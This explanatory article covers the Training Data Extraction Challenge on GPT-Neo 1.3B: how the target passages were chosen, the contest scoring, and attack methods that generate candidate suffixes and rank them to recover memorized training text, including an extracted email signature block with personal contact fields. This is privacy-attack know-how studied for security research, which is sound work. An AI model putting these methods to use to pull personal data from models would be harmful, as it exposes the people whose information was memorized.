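# The 2022–2023 Training Data Extraction Challenge on GPT-Neo: task, attacks and results

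## Memorized training text and why the challenge was held

The Training Data Extraction Challenge was a public contest in recovering training text from a language model. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, opened it in August 2022 in connection with SaTML 2023, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants received the 50-token openings of passages from the model's training data and had to make the model produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The model was GPT-Neo 1.3B, and the passages came from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text. The organizers wanted better attacks because researchers already had good evidence that language models memorize parts of their training data and that existing attacks recovered very little of it.

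### How a language model scores text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies these step-by-step probabilities together. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

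Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with logarithms. The loss of a text is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and the perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad P=e^{L}$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the whole text has probability 1/64. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39. The perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss would be about 0.06 and the perplexity about 1.06. Memorized text tends to have a low loss, as in the second case, but so does text that is merely easy to continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. This makes it hard to detect memorization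 from the loss alone.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on the training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the ideal solution would be to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Large models come nowhere near this on average, but the paper's central finding was that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorized certain individual passages. Its loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on text held back for testing. Many people had taken such small gaps as a sign that large models would not leak their data, but the gap is an average and can hide exceptions.

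To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a next token from the model's probabilities and appends it. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, sampling produces the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99, it succeeds about six times in ten. Greedy decoding gets the passage right in both cases.

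### GPT-Neo and the Pile

GPT-Neo came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on a chat server in 2020 and set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data and had given few details about it, so the group assembled its own dataset, the Pile. According to EleutherAI's *year one* (2021), the paper on the Pile went online on New Year's Day 2021, and the weights of two GPT-Neo models followed on 21 March, after months in storage. The "1.3B" in the smaller model's name means 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models in the family range from 125 million parameters to 6 billion for the largest, GPT-J, and all are very small by 2026 standards.

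Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe a corpus of 825 GiB from 22 sources. Web pages are the largest part, at 227 GiB, and GitHub code makes up 95 GiB. The rest includes books, biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, chat logs and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The builders gave extra weight to sources they considered good, so one pass over the Pile contains English Wikipedia three times and the Enron emails twice. The corpus therefore repeats some text by design, and models memorize repeated text most.

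A contest could use GPT-Neo and the Pile because both were public. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training set, so in the GPT-2 study Carlini and colleagues had to search the web for each passage they suspected was memorized, then ask OpenAI to check it against the original data. Anyone who downloads the Pile can look up a passage's true continuation.

### Memorization, extraction and targets

Current work distinguishes memorization from extraction, though the two words are often used interchangeably. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training sequence as memorized if the model gives it unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction happens only when a prompt makes the model output the memorized sequence, so a model can memorize a passage that no known prompt extracts.

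Measuring memorization requires a more mechanical definition. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) called a string $s$ *extractable with $k$ tokens of context* if some $k$-token string $p$ comes immediately before $s$ in the training data and the model outputs $s$ when prompted with $p$ under greedy decoding. The challenge kept this prefix-and-suffix form, with 50 tokens in each part, but let entrants choose the decoding method.

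A match of this kind can occur without memorization. Almost any capable model will repeat a sentence on request, whether or not the sentence was in its training data, and some continuations are predictable. Cooper and colleagues measured the effect of predictability on Wikipedia articles with OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set. The model reproduced 10-token continuations of articles from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from inside it. They therefore require any claim of memorization to include a comparison with similar unseen text. A lucky prediction is far less likely over 50 tokens than over 10, but still possible. The contest counted any correct suffix, whether or not the model had memorized it.

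In an untargeted extraction attack, the adversary looks for any memorized text, while in a targeted attack the adversary is given a prefix and must find the text that follows it in the training data. Google Research's contest page, *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), illustrates a targeted attack with the sentence "My phone number is 123-4567". The attacker receives "My phone number is" and has to answer "123-4567". Recovering another person's number word for word from elsewhere in the corpus would be a success in an untargeted attack but an error in a targeted one.

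The organizers gave two reasons for choosing targeted extraction. It matters more for security, because an adversary who can recover information on a chosen subject is more dangerous than one who recovers arbitrary, possibly dull text. It is also easier to score, because the organizers only have to compare each guess with one known suffix, rather than search more than 800 GB of training text for a match.

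This setup is convenient, but it generously assumes that the attacker already has the exact 50 tokens that come before the secret. Carlini and colleagues conceded in the 2022 study that prompting with real training data measures the worst case and isn't always possible in a practical attack. The assumption is realistic in some cases, though. Ishihara's 2023 survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, mentions news articles whose opening is free to read while the rest is behind a paywall.

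### The two studies behind the contest

The GPT-2 study used an untargeted attack. Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens by each of three methods: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness over the first 20 tokens, and from snippets of 5 to 10 tokens of web text. They ranked each set of samples by six measures. One was GPT-2's perplexity. Others compared GPT-2's score with that of a smaller GPT-2, or with how well the compression program zlib could shrink the text, so that passages easy for any method would rank lower. They picked 100 samples to check from each of the 18 combinations, 1,800 in all.

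Of these, 604 were memorized. They included log files and software licences, as well as one individual's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address. The yield depended heavily on the prompts and the ranking measure. Ranking samples from the empty prompt by perplexity alone gave 9 memorized passages in 100, while using web-text prompts and the zlib comparison gave 67.

Six hundred passages are a very small share of 40 GB. The contest page and the 2022 study both put the share at 0.00000015%, but that can't be right, since it would amount to 60 bytes. Six hundred samples of 256 tokens come to roughly half a megabyte, or about 0.001%. Either figure was only a lower bound on the amount memorized, and the obvious question was how much higher the true amount was.

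In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues took passages from the Pile, prompted GPT-Neo models with all but the last 50 tokens of each, and counted how often greedy decoding reproduced those 50 tokens exactly. They used uniform random samples to estimate the overall amount of memorized text. A second sample, of roughly 500,000 sequences, over-represented text that occurs many times in the corpus, because uniform sampling would rarely select it.

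On the duplicate-heavy sample, extraction rose steadily with model size, the number of copies in the training data, and prompt length. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of them from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, so short prompts missed much of the memorized text. To see how much of this was ordinary prediction, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, against 40% for GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model later used in the contest. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-Neo had memorized most of what it reproduced, but the 40% figure can't be generalized to the Pile as a whole because the sample favored duplicated text.

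The uniform samples give a better idea of that. With 950 tokens of context, GPT-J reproduced the next 50 in 7% of cases and the largest GPT-2 model in 2%. The paper's cautious lower bound, based on results like these, is that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from GPT-J and not from GPT-2. The contest page says more loosely that models memorize "as much as *a few percent*" of their training data. Both figures are at least a thousand times the yield of the GPT-2 attack, but they come from researchers who had access to the training set. The 2022 paper concluded that extracting this data in practice would take "qualitatively new attack strategies". A few months later, all six of its authors were among the organizers of a contest to find such strategies.

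Research has since moved to much larger systems. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the near-verbatim extraction of two entire in-copyright books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Estimates of how much training data models memorize still vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes a range from earlier work of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

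### Organizers and timetable

The organizers were Nicholas Carlini, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Daphne Ippolito, Matthew Jagielski, Katherine Lee, Milad Nasr, Florian Tramèr and Chiyuan Zhang. The same eight people wrote *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), which lists Tramèr at ETH Zurich and the others at Google Research, with a second affiliation at Cornell for Lee. But the contest page carries a notice that the challenge was not an officially supported Google project, and there was no prize. SaTML accepted three competitions for its first meeting, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* (2023). MICO was another SaTML contest, on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data.

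Google Research announced this timetable:

- 22 August 2022: the rules come out, with 15,000 practice passages and their correct suffixes.
- 14 November: the organizers release 1,000 prefixes for a validation round, a rehearsal in which teams can compare themselves with one another.
- 9 December: the validation round closes. Scores and correct suffixes follow on the 14th.
- 20 January 2023: teams hand in their final code.
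- 23 January: the organizers release 1,000 new prefixes for the test.
- 27 January: the test round closes, and teams submit their guesses with a short paper on their method.

The conference opened in Raleigh, North Carolina, twelve days later.

### Generating and ranking

Most extraction attacks, in the contest and outside it, work in two stages. The attacker first has the model generate many texts, then scores each one for how likely it is to be real training data and keeps the best. Ishihara calls these stages candidate generation and membership inference. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, which tested its methods on GPT-Neo 1.3B, calls the process "generating-then-ranking". The earlier GPT-2 attack also worked this way, with 600,000 samples and six measures.

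When the prefix is fixed, generation means producing several candidate suffixes for the same 50 tokens, by varying the decoding or adding something to the prompt. Ranking means picking one candidate for each prefix, then ordering the chosen guesses by confidence across all prefixes, because the contest score counted correct answers only up to the 100th mistake. One entry, *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (2023), kept the two stages strictly separate. It first aimed to recover as many correct suffixes as possible, then used a trained classifier to judge which of the generated texts were genuine. Ranking can't recover a correct suffix that was never generated, and a poor ranking can still place a more fluent wrong suffix above a correct one that was.

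## How the benchmark passages were chosen

The contest passages are not a random sample of the Pile. The organizers kept only text that GPT-Neo 1.3B could already reproduce under favorable conditions, and Google Research describes the result as "somewhat easy-to-extract". Each passage had to meet two conditions:

- Some length of prefix makes the model generate the 50-token suffix exactly.
- The 50-token prefix has only one continuation anywhere in the Pile's training text.

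The organizers chose only suffixes that the model outputs when prompted with some number of the tokens immediately before them. That number did not have to be 50. Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023) note in *ETHICIST*, a paper presenting an attack on the same passages, that it may be larger. The model may therefore not output the suffix when prompted with only the 50 tokens that attackers receive.

### The selection procedure

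Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, give a more detailed account of the procedure. The three had entered the contest themselves, with *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, and later followed its recipe to build a similar benchmark for program code. By their account, the organizers:

1. took the distinct 150-token sequences in the Pile and kept those that occur at least five times;
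2. cut each one into a "pre-prefix", a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each;
3. prompted GPT-Neo with the pre-prefix and prefix together, 100 tokens in all, using greedy decoding;
4. kept the sequence if the model output the suffix exactly.

This account is second-hand and doesn't quite match the released files. Google Research supplies 100 tokens of earlier context with each practice passage, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues report 50. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used the practice passages to study how to make a model forget text. Their paper, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, gives the passages' length as 200 tokens, which agrees with Google Research. Both versions could be right if the organizers tested with 100 tokens of context and then released 50 more. The contest page mentions neither the five copies nor a fixed length for the test.

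### Whether 50 tokens are enough

The organizers argued from the two conditions that "a sufficiently strong attack should be able to perfectly complete the suffix". The model can produce every suffix, so the information must be in its weights, and each 50-token prefix identifies a single suffix.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. If a prefix has only one continuation in the Pile, someone who can search the Pile can find the suffix, though the rules forbade this. The model can't search its training data, so it may need a cue from further back, such as a company name 80 tokens earlier, before the correct continuation becomes the most likely one.

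The conditions guarantee only that some context makes the model output the suffix. If the model needed 100 tokens of context, an attacker could get the suffix by placing the right 50-token string, such as the real earlier text, in front of the prefix. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible string. But GPT-Neo has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{235}$ such strings, and the attacker would still have to recognize the right suffix among the outputs. How many suffixes a practical attack can recover is therefore an empirical question.

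When Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B only the 50-token prefixes of the 1,000 validation passages, it reproduced 45.6% of the suffixes with greedy decoding. They report that the organizers also used greedy decoding. If so, more than half of the passages qualified only because the model was given context that the attacker doesn't get.

Their code benchmark is a cleaner check because they selected the passages themselves. They collected 1,000 Python passages that CodeGen-2B-Mono, a code model from Salesforce, could complete from 100 tokens. When they removed the first 50 of those tokens, the same model completed 30.3% of the passages. About 40% of the passages were not completed by any of the 13 models they compared, while 73 passages were completed by 12 of them.

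Stronger attacks recover some of the suffixes that greedy decoding misses, but Zhang and colleagues found that for more than 30% of their test passages, GPT-Neo 1.3B never produced the right suffix, even with a trained prompt and 100 attempts per prefix. A better attack might still find those suffixes.

The best evidence for the organizers' optimism comes from larger models. Using the same 50-token validation prefixes, Al-Kaswan and colleagues extracted 72.8% of the continuations from the 6.9-billion-parameter model in EleutherAI's Pythia family and 77.9% from a 16-billion-parameter Salesforce model, both trained on the Pile. So for most of the passages, 50 tokens are enough for some model trained on the text to reproduce the continuation. But larger models memorize more, and the contest was about extracting text from the 1.3B model.

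### One continuation or one occurrence

*Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* states that each 100-token sequence appears only once in the training set. The contest page says only that each prefix has a unique continuation, which is a different property. A prefix that appears in 5,000 files, followed by the same text each time, has one continuation but 5,000 occurrences. A passage can also occur just once while its prefix appears elsewhere with other continuations.

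Let $N(p)$ be the number of times the prefix $p$ occurs with at least 50 tokens after it, and $N(ps)$ the number of times $p$ is followed directly by the suffix $s$. The continuation is unique if $N(ps)=N(p)$, and the prefix and suffix occur together only once if $N(ps)=1$.

The difference matters for privacy. If someone's phone number appears in only one document, a model that memorizes text after one exposure puts them at much greater risk than a model that memorizes only text repeated hundreds of times.

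The claim that each passage "appears only once" is almost certainly wrong for the set as a whole. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report a minimum of five copies, which contradicts it. The passages include Enron emails, which the Pile contains twice. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce strings repeated only a few times, so a filter that keeps what GPT-Neo can reproduce will mostly keep text with many copies. *Bag of Tricks* also prints passages from standard software licences, which programmers paste into many files. A few passages could still appear only once, but only a search of the Pile could show whether any do.

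Without the uniqueness condition, a model could answer with a continuation from its training data and get no credit because the benchmark used a different one. Al-Kaswan and colleagues couldn't enforce the condition for code because they didn't have every model's training data, and they give this as one possible reason why their extraction rates were lower on code than on the contest passages. The undercount can be large. Carlini and colleagues observed considerably more memorization when they accepted any output that appeared anywhere in the training set.

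### What the passages contain

Jang and colleagues count 16 kinds of source among the practice passages. Their experiments use eight of them: court opinions, program code, software licences, Enron emails, books, web pages, patents and biomedical papers.

Many of the published examples are boilerplate. *Bag of Tricks* prints the copyright header of a Sun Microsystems source file, a Texas Instruments licence, the MIT licence and the Creative Commons notice from a blog. Zhang and colleagues show an online shop's terms of sale. Jang and colleagues include a list of HarperCollins offices in four countries, with postal and web addresses, from the back of one of the publisher's books. GPT-Neo 1.3B was prompted with 100 tokens of this text and reproduced the rest except for the endings of two web addresses.

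In the licence examples printed in *Bag of Tricks*, the suffixes don't directly follow the prefixes. In the MIT licence example, the printed prefix ends at "the rights to", about 100 tokens before the warranty disclaimer in the suffix. The paper probably prints the first 50 tokens of the 200-token record, which belong to the earlier context, instead of the prefix that the attacker received.

Some of the text is sensitive. Zhang and colleagues print a suffix that their attack extracted from GPT-Neo 1.3B after a prefix containing the header of a forwarded email, in the style of the Enron collection. The suffix is a signature block with a person's name, office, phone, fax, mobile, pager and home fax numbers, and email address. The researchers masked most of the details. Signature blocks are also a kind of boilerplate because a mail program adds the same one to every message, and that repetition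 may be why the model memorized this one.

### Near-duplicates

Licence text comes in many slightly different versions. One programmer starts each line with a number sign and another with two slashes, and the lines break in different places. The same licence therefore reaches the model as different sequences of tokens.

The model trains on all these versions, so the same wording repeats far more often than a count of exact copies would show. Carlini and colleagues found that extraction rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that sequences with more duplicates in the Pile are easier to extract.

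The variants also make an exact match harder. In one example from *Bag of Tricks*, the model reproduces the wording of the MIT licence's warranty disclaimer correctly but puts a line break after "OF", while the target has it before. This counts as wrong under the contest's rules, although the model has plainly memorised the licence. The uniqueness condition doesn't prevent this, because a prefix with particular line breaks can have a single continuation in the Pile while hundreds of near-identical prefixes continue differently.

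Near-duplicates can also remain after the data is cleaned. EleutherAI trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of the Pile with duplicate files removed. On the contest passages, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found almost no difference between the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data (71.8%) and the original (72.8%). They suggest that removing whole duplicate files still leaves the same licence at the top of many different files. But EleutherAI trained the second set for one and a half passes over the smaller corpus, which put back some of the repetition and could also explain the result.

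Jang and colleagues reached a different conclusion by testing OPT, a family of models trained on part of a deduplicated Pile and on other text. Given the true preceding tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model predicted 67.1% of tokens in the contest passages correctly, against 92.2% for GPT-Neo 1.3B. They took this gap as confirmation that deduplication helps. The gap is weaker evidence than the Pythia comparison because OPT may never have seen some of the passages.

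Similar passages may also help attackers who train on the practice set. When Jang and colleagues made GPT-Neo forget the passages in batches, it forgot the later batches much faster than the first, and they suspected this was because the passages were too similar. An attack trained on thousands of licences and email signatures could likewise do better on a test set that contains similar ones.

### The released sets

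Google Research sampled the 15,000 practice passages, 1,000 validation passages and 1,000 test passages in the same way. The organizers couldn't host the text themselves, so they published pointers into the Pile and a script to retrieve the passages. A collaborator at ETH Zurich put the data in a separate, unofficial repository. The pointers are less useful without the Pile, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues note was no longer publicly available by December 2023, after a takedown request over its Books3 collection.

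The three sets add up to 17,000 passages, but the contest page lists a total of 20,000 with no explanation for the difference. It's also unclear whether the test answers were ever released. Their release was scheduled for 27 January 2023, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe the test samples as unreleased.

Researchers have therefore tested their attacks on different passages. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023), for example, draws a new random test set from the practice passages for each of five runs.

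| Study | Passages for development | Passages for testing |
|---|---|---|
| *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo* | first 14,000 practice passages | last 1,000 practice passages, then the validation set |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,000, of which 1,400 for validation | 1,000 chosen at random |
| *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data* | 14,000 | 1,000 chosen at random, five times |
| *Bag of Tricks* | 19,000 | 1,000 |
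| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | none | the validation set |

The 19,000 in *Bag of Tricks* is more than the released sets contain, so the figure may be based on the total of 20,000 on the contest page. With 1,000 test passages and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between attacks tested on different passages is very weak evidence that one attack is better.

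### Compared with randomly drawn text

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on these passages are much higher than they would be on text drawn at random from the Pile. As an indication of the difference, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-Neo 1.3B predicted 92.2% of tokens correctly in the contest passages, but 33.3% in 10,000 passages of the same length from the part of the Pile held back from training.

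Language models in general do not complete these passages easily, though. The largest GPT-2 model that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried completed 1.8% of the validation suffixes, compared with about 6% for GPT-2 on Carlini and colleagues' duplicate-heavy sample. The uniqueness condition probably removed many of the easy cases, since a run of repeated symbols can usually continue in more than one way. The remaining passages are mostly text that GPT-Neo learned from the Pile.

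A success rate from the contest therefore can't be read as a share of the training data. If 1% of the Pile met the organizers' conditions, for example, a method that recovered 45.6% of the contest passages would recover less than half a percent of the corpus, assuming those passages are typical of all that qualify.

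## The contest rules, the score and the standings

Entrants had to recover suffixes and judge which of their guesses were likely to be right. They could use at most 24 hours of computing on fixed hardware. The organizers read each team's list of guesses from the top and stopped at the 100th wrong one. The score was the share of the 1,000 suffixes that the team had guessed correctly by then. Most papers that use the contest passages report a different measure, sometimes under the same name, so readers have to convert those figures to compare them with contest scores, or leave them out of the comparison.

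### The submission file

Each submission was a CSV file with one guess per row. A row gave the passage's number and the 50 tokens of the guessed suffix, written as GPT-Neo's numeric token IDs. Google Research asked teams to sort their guesses from most to least confident.

Teams could otherwise fill the list as they liked. They could make several guesses for one prefix and none for another, or put a second guess for a prefix far below the first. A file could hold up to 100,000 guesses, an average of 100 per prefix. Only the first 1,100 rows could affect the score, because at most 1,000 guesses could be right and the score allowed 100 wrong ones. The organizers offered to use the remaining rows to plot a full precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of guesses so far that are right, and recall is the share of all 1,000 suffixes found so far. Further down the list, recall rises and precision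 usually falls.

Each team also had to email its code, a two- to five-page description of the attack and a list of its members. The code had to take only the prefixes as input and reproduce the team's results. The organizers planned to run it themselves to check how long it took. They supplied a scoring program, a sample submission of random numbers and a simple baseline attack, which took a few hours on one graphics card, or a few minutes with fewer attempts per prefix.

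### How the score works

Let $e$ be the number of right guesses above the 100th wrong one. The contest score is then

$$\text{recall at 100 errors}=\frac{e}{1000}$$

In a smaller, hypothetical contest with ten prefixes, the organizers stop at the second error. An attacker has ten guesses: two for prefix 1, none for prefix 6 and one for each of the others. Six of the guesses are right. The table shows two ways to order the ten guesses.

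| Row | First ordering | Second ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prefix 3, right | prefix 3, right |
| 2 | prefix 7, right | prefix 7, right |
| 3 | prefix 1, wrong | prefix 9, right |
| 4 | prefix 9, right | prefix 2, right |
| 5 | prefix 1 again, right | prefix 10, right |
| 6 | prefix 5, wrong: **stop** | prefix 1, wrong |
| 7 | prefix 2, right | prefix 1 again, right |
| 8 | prefix 10, right | prefix 5, wrong: **stop** |
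| 9 | prefix 4, wrong | prefix 4, wrong |
| 10 | prefix 8, wrong | prefix 8, wrong |

With the first ordering, the organizers stop at row 6 after four correct guesses, so the score is 40%. The correct guesses for prefixes 2 and 10 come after that row and don't count. With the second ordering, the organizers reach row 8 and find all six correct guesses, so the score is 60%. An attacker who submitted the same ten guesses but put prefixes 4 and 5 first would score zero.

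The best strategy is to sort the guesses from most to least likely to be right. Suppose two neighboring guesses, for different prefixes, are independently right with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If the attacker can make one more error without ending the count, the organizers will read both guesses, so their order makes no difference. If the next error ends the count, putting the guess with probability $p$ first yields $p+pq$ right answers on average, and the reverse order yields $q+pq$, so the first order is better when $p>q$.

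The same reasoning determines when a second guess for a prefix is worth making. Only one suffix is right, so the probabilities of a prefix's candidates can't add up to more than 1, and the second-best candidate can't have a probability above one half. It therefore rarely belongs near the top of the list, but further down it can be better than another prefix's best guess. If a prefix has two candidates with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the attacker should list both before another prefix's best guess with a probability of 0.2.

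The contest measured recall at a fixed number of errors, so even a weak attack got a score. The organizers could instead have fixed the recall and measured precision, for instance by counting a team's wrong guesses before it found 350 suffixes, but then a team that never found 350 would have had no score.

### Why 100 errors and 24 hours

The organizers wanted to measure recall, precision and speed together, but the contest needed a single number. They therefore limited the errors and the running time and ranked teams on recall.

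The organizers chose both limits, 100 errors and 24 hours, after testing existing attacks. At 100 errors, these attacks had a recall of about 35%, which left plenty of room for improvement. That is 350 correct guesses in the first 450 rows of the list, a precision of 78%. Most existing attacks stopped improving after somewhat more than 10 hours of computing. The organizers allowed 24 hours, hoping to limit how much a team could gain from faster code alone.

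The organizers promised to announce the exact hardware along with the validation prefixes. Until then, teams could assume "something like" a P100 (a data-center graphics card that Nvidia introduced in 2016) and a processor with fewer than ten cores. The contest page still had this provisional wording in 2024.

The time limit probably did not constrain at least one entry. *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* reports that generating 100 candidates for each of 1,000 prefixes took about an hour on a consumer Nvidia RTX 3080, and that ranking them took a few seconds. At that rate, a full day would allow about 2,400 candidates per prefix. The three entrants, from Delft University of Technology, decided against simply adding more candidates because this would also have caused more ranking errors.

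The organizers didn't specify whether the 24-hour limit included training done in advance. The limit covers the run that produces the guesses, and a team could spend much longer than a day training a classifier or a prompt on the 15,000 practice passages.

### Rules against shortcuts

The rules forbade entrants from looking up the test passages in the Pile or on the web. The organizers admitted that cheating would be easy and told entrants that they would most likely not notice it. Anyone could search the Pile for a test prefix and copy the text that follows, and many of the passages are also on the web.

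As their main safeguard, the organizers required any team that wanted to appear on the official leaderboard to submit its code before they released the test prefixes. They would run the code to confirm that it produced the submitted answers in time, and they promised not to publish it. After the release, a team could make only minimal changes, and only in "extremely exceptional" cases where the code needed them to run on the new prefixes.

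Teams didn't know the test prefixes when they finished their programs, so it was difficult to add answers by hand. A program could still store common Pile text, such as software licences, and look up the continuation. The organizers would have had to read the code as well as run it to catch that. Under the timetable, teams only had to email a CSV file for the validation round, which came before the code deadline, so those scores depended more on trust.

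Entrants couldn't query any other model trained on the Pile, because larger models memorize more. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' later tests, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 56.3% of the validation suffixes with greedy decoding, almost 11 percentage points more than the 1.3B model.

Contestants could use models trained on data that doesn't significantly overlap with the Pile. Such a model is unlikely to produce the right suffix itself, but comparing its scores with GPT-Neo's can help with ranking.

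### What the papers' metrics mean

Candidate coverage is the share of prefixes whose candidates include the right suffix. The exact-match rate is the share for which the attacker's single chosen suffix is right. The contest score also depends on how well the attacker orders the chosen suffixes. With one guess per prefix, the contest score can't exceed the exact-match rate, which can't exceed the coverage.

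These measures can differ widely for the same attack. In tests on the last 1,000 practice passages, the attack in *Targeted Attack* had a coverage of 66.9%, an exact-match rate of 49.8% and a contest-style score of 40.5%. It chose the right suffix for 498 of the 1,000 passages, but 93 of those did not count towards the score because they came after the 100th error. The most prominent figure in the paper's abstract, 69%, is the coverage in a smaller trial on 100 prefixes.

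Papers use the words "recall" and "precision" for several of these quantities:

| Source | Name in the paper | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Targeted Attack* | recall, in the generation step | candidate coverage |
| *Targeted Attack* | recall at a 10% false positive rate | recall at 100 errors, the contest score |
| *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* | precision, $M_P$ | exact-match rate |
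| *Bag of Tricks* | recall, $M_R$ | precision at the 100th error |
| *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* | exact extraction rate | exact-match rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | recall | exact-match rate |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | exact match rate | exact-match rate with greedy decoding |

**The "10% false positive rate".** The procedure described in *Targeted Attack* is the contest's own: go down the ordered list, count the right guesses and stop when the errors reach 10%, which means 100 errors for 1,000 prefixes. A false positive rate is a different quantity. It is a standard measure in membership inference, and it gives the share of all wrong items that a test accepts as right:

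$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here $FP$ is the number of wrong guesses the attacker accepts, and $TN$ is the number of wrong guesses the attacker rejects. In the Delft team's test, 502 of the 1,000 chosen suffixes were wrong, so a false positive rate of 10% by this definition would have allowed about 50 errors. The contest allowed 100, a rate of about 20%. With a limit of 50 errors, the attack would probably have scored below 40.5%.

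The contest always allows 100 errors, whereas the number allowed by a 10% false positive rate depends on how many wrong suffixes the attacker ranks. If a better generation method left only 300 wrong suffixes, a 10% rate would allow 30 errors. If an attacker ranked all 100,000 candidates instead of one per prefix, at least 99,000 would be wrong, assuming no duplicates, and a 10% rate would allow at least 9,900 errors.

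Nor does the phrase mean that 10% of the counted guesses were wrong. With 405 right and 100 wrong, the share is 19.8%.

**The "recall" in *Bag of Tricks*.** Yu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab in Singapore and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, correctly describe the contest metric as the number of right suffixes, $e$, when the errors reach a set limit. In their tables, though, they report

$$M_R=\frac{e}{e+100},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{100\,M_R}{1-M_R}$$

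$M_R$ measures precision, whereas the contest score measures recall. The paper's two baselines, with $M_R$ of 65.6% and 76.5%, come to about 191 and 326 correct suffixes, or contest scores of 19.1% and 32.6%. The highest $M_R$ it reports for GPT-Neo 1.3B, 77.6%, comes to about 346. That attack therefore recovered about a third of the suffixes within the error limit, rather than the more than three quarters that a recall of 77.6% would mean. The Delft team's 405 suffixes would give an $M_R$ of 80.2%, though the team tested on different passages.

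$M_R$ also makes large differences look small. One percentage point corresponds to about 18 suffixes recovered before the 100th error when $M_R$ is near 77%, and to 8 or 9 when it is near 66%. When Yu and colleagues moved one of their combined methods from GPT-Neo 1.3B to the 2.7B model, which the contest rules didn't allow, $M_R$ rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, while the number of these suffixes rose from about 344 to about 440.

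A better exact-match rate doesn't guarantee a better contest score. In one of the paper's experiments, a change in decoding raised the exact-match rate from 37.0% to 48.9%, the equivalent of 119 more right suffixes in 1,000. But $M_R$ went from 76.5% to 76.4%, so $e$ stayed at about 325. The additional right answers must have ranked below the 100th error or pushed other right answers below it. With beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial suffixes at once, wider beams likewise raised the exact-match rate to about 51% and left $M_R$ between 76.2% and 76.4%. It's odd that so many more right answers had no effect on the top of the list, and the paper doesn't explain it.

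### The standings

The organizers planned to publish every team's validation score on 14 December 2022 and to rank the final entries on an official leaderboard. The contest page, last updated in May 2024, still describes both as future events. Neither the page nor the published papers on these attacks give official standings for either round.

The only available information about any team's rank comes from an entrant. In a later paper on code models, Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe "the winning entry" as one that generated 100 suffixes per prefix and used a trained binary classifier to pick the right one. They cite their own contest paper for this, so they are claiming first place. The claim may well be true, since they took part and presented their attack at the conference, but they give no test score, ranks for other teams or statement from the organizers. If the test passages were never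 released, outsiders also can't check the claim by rescoring the entries.

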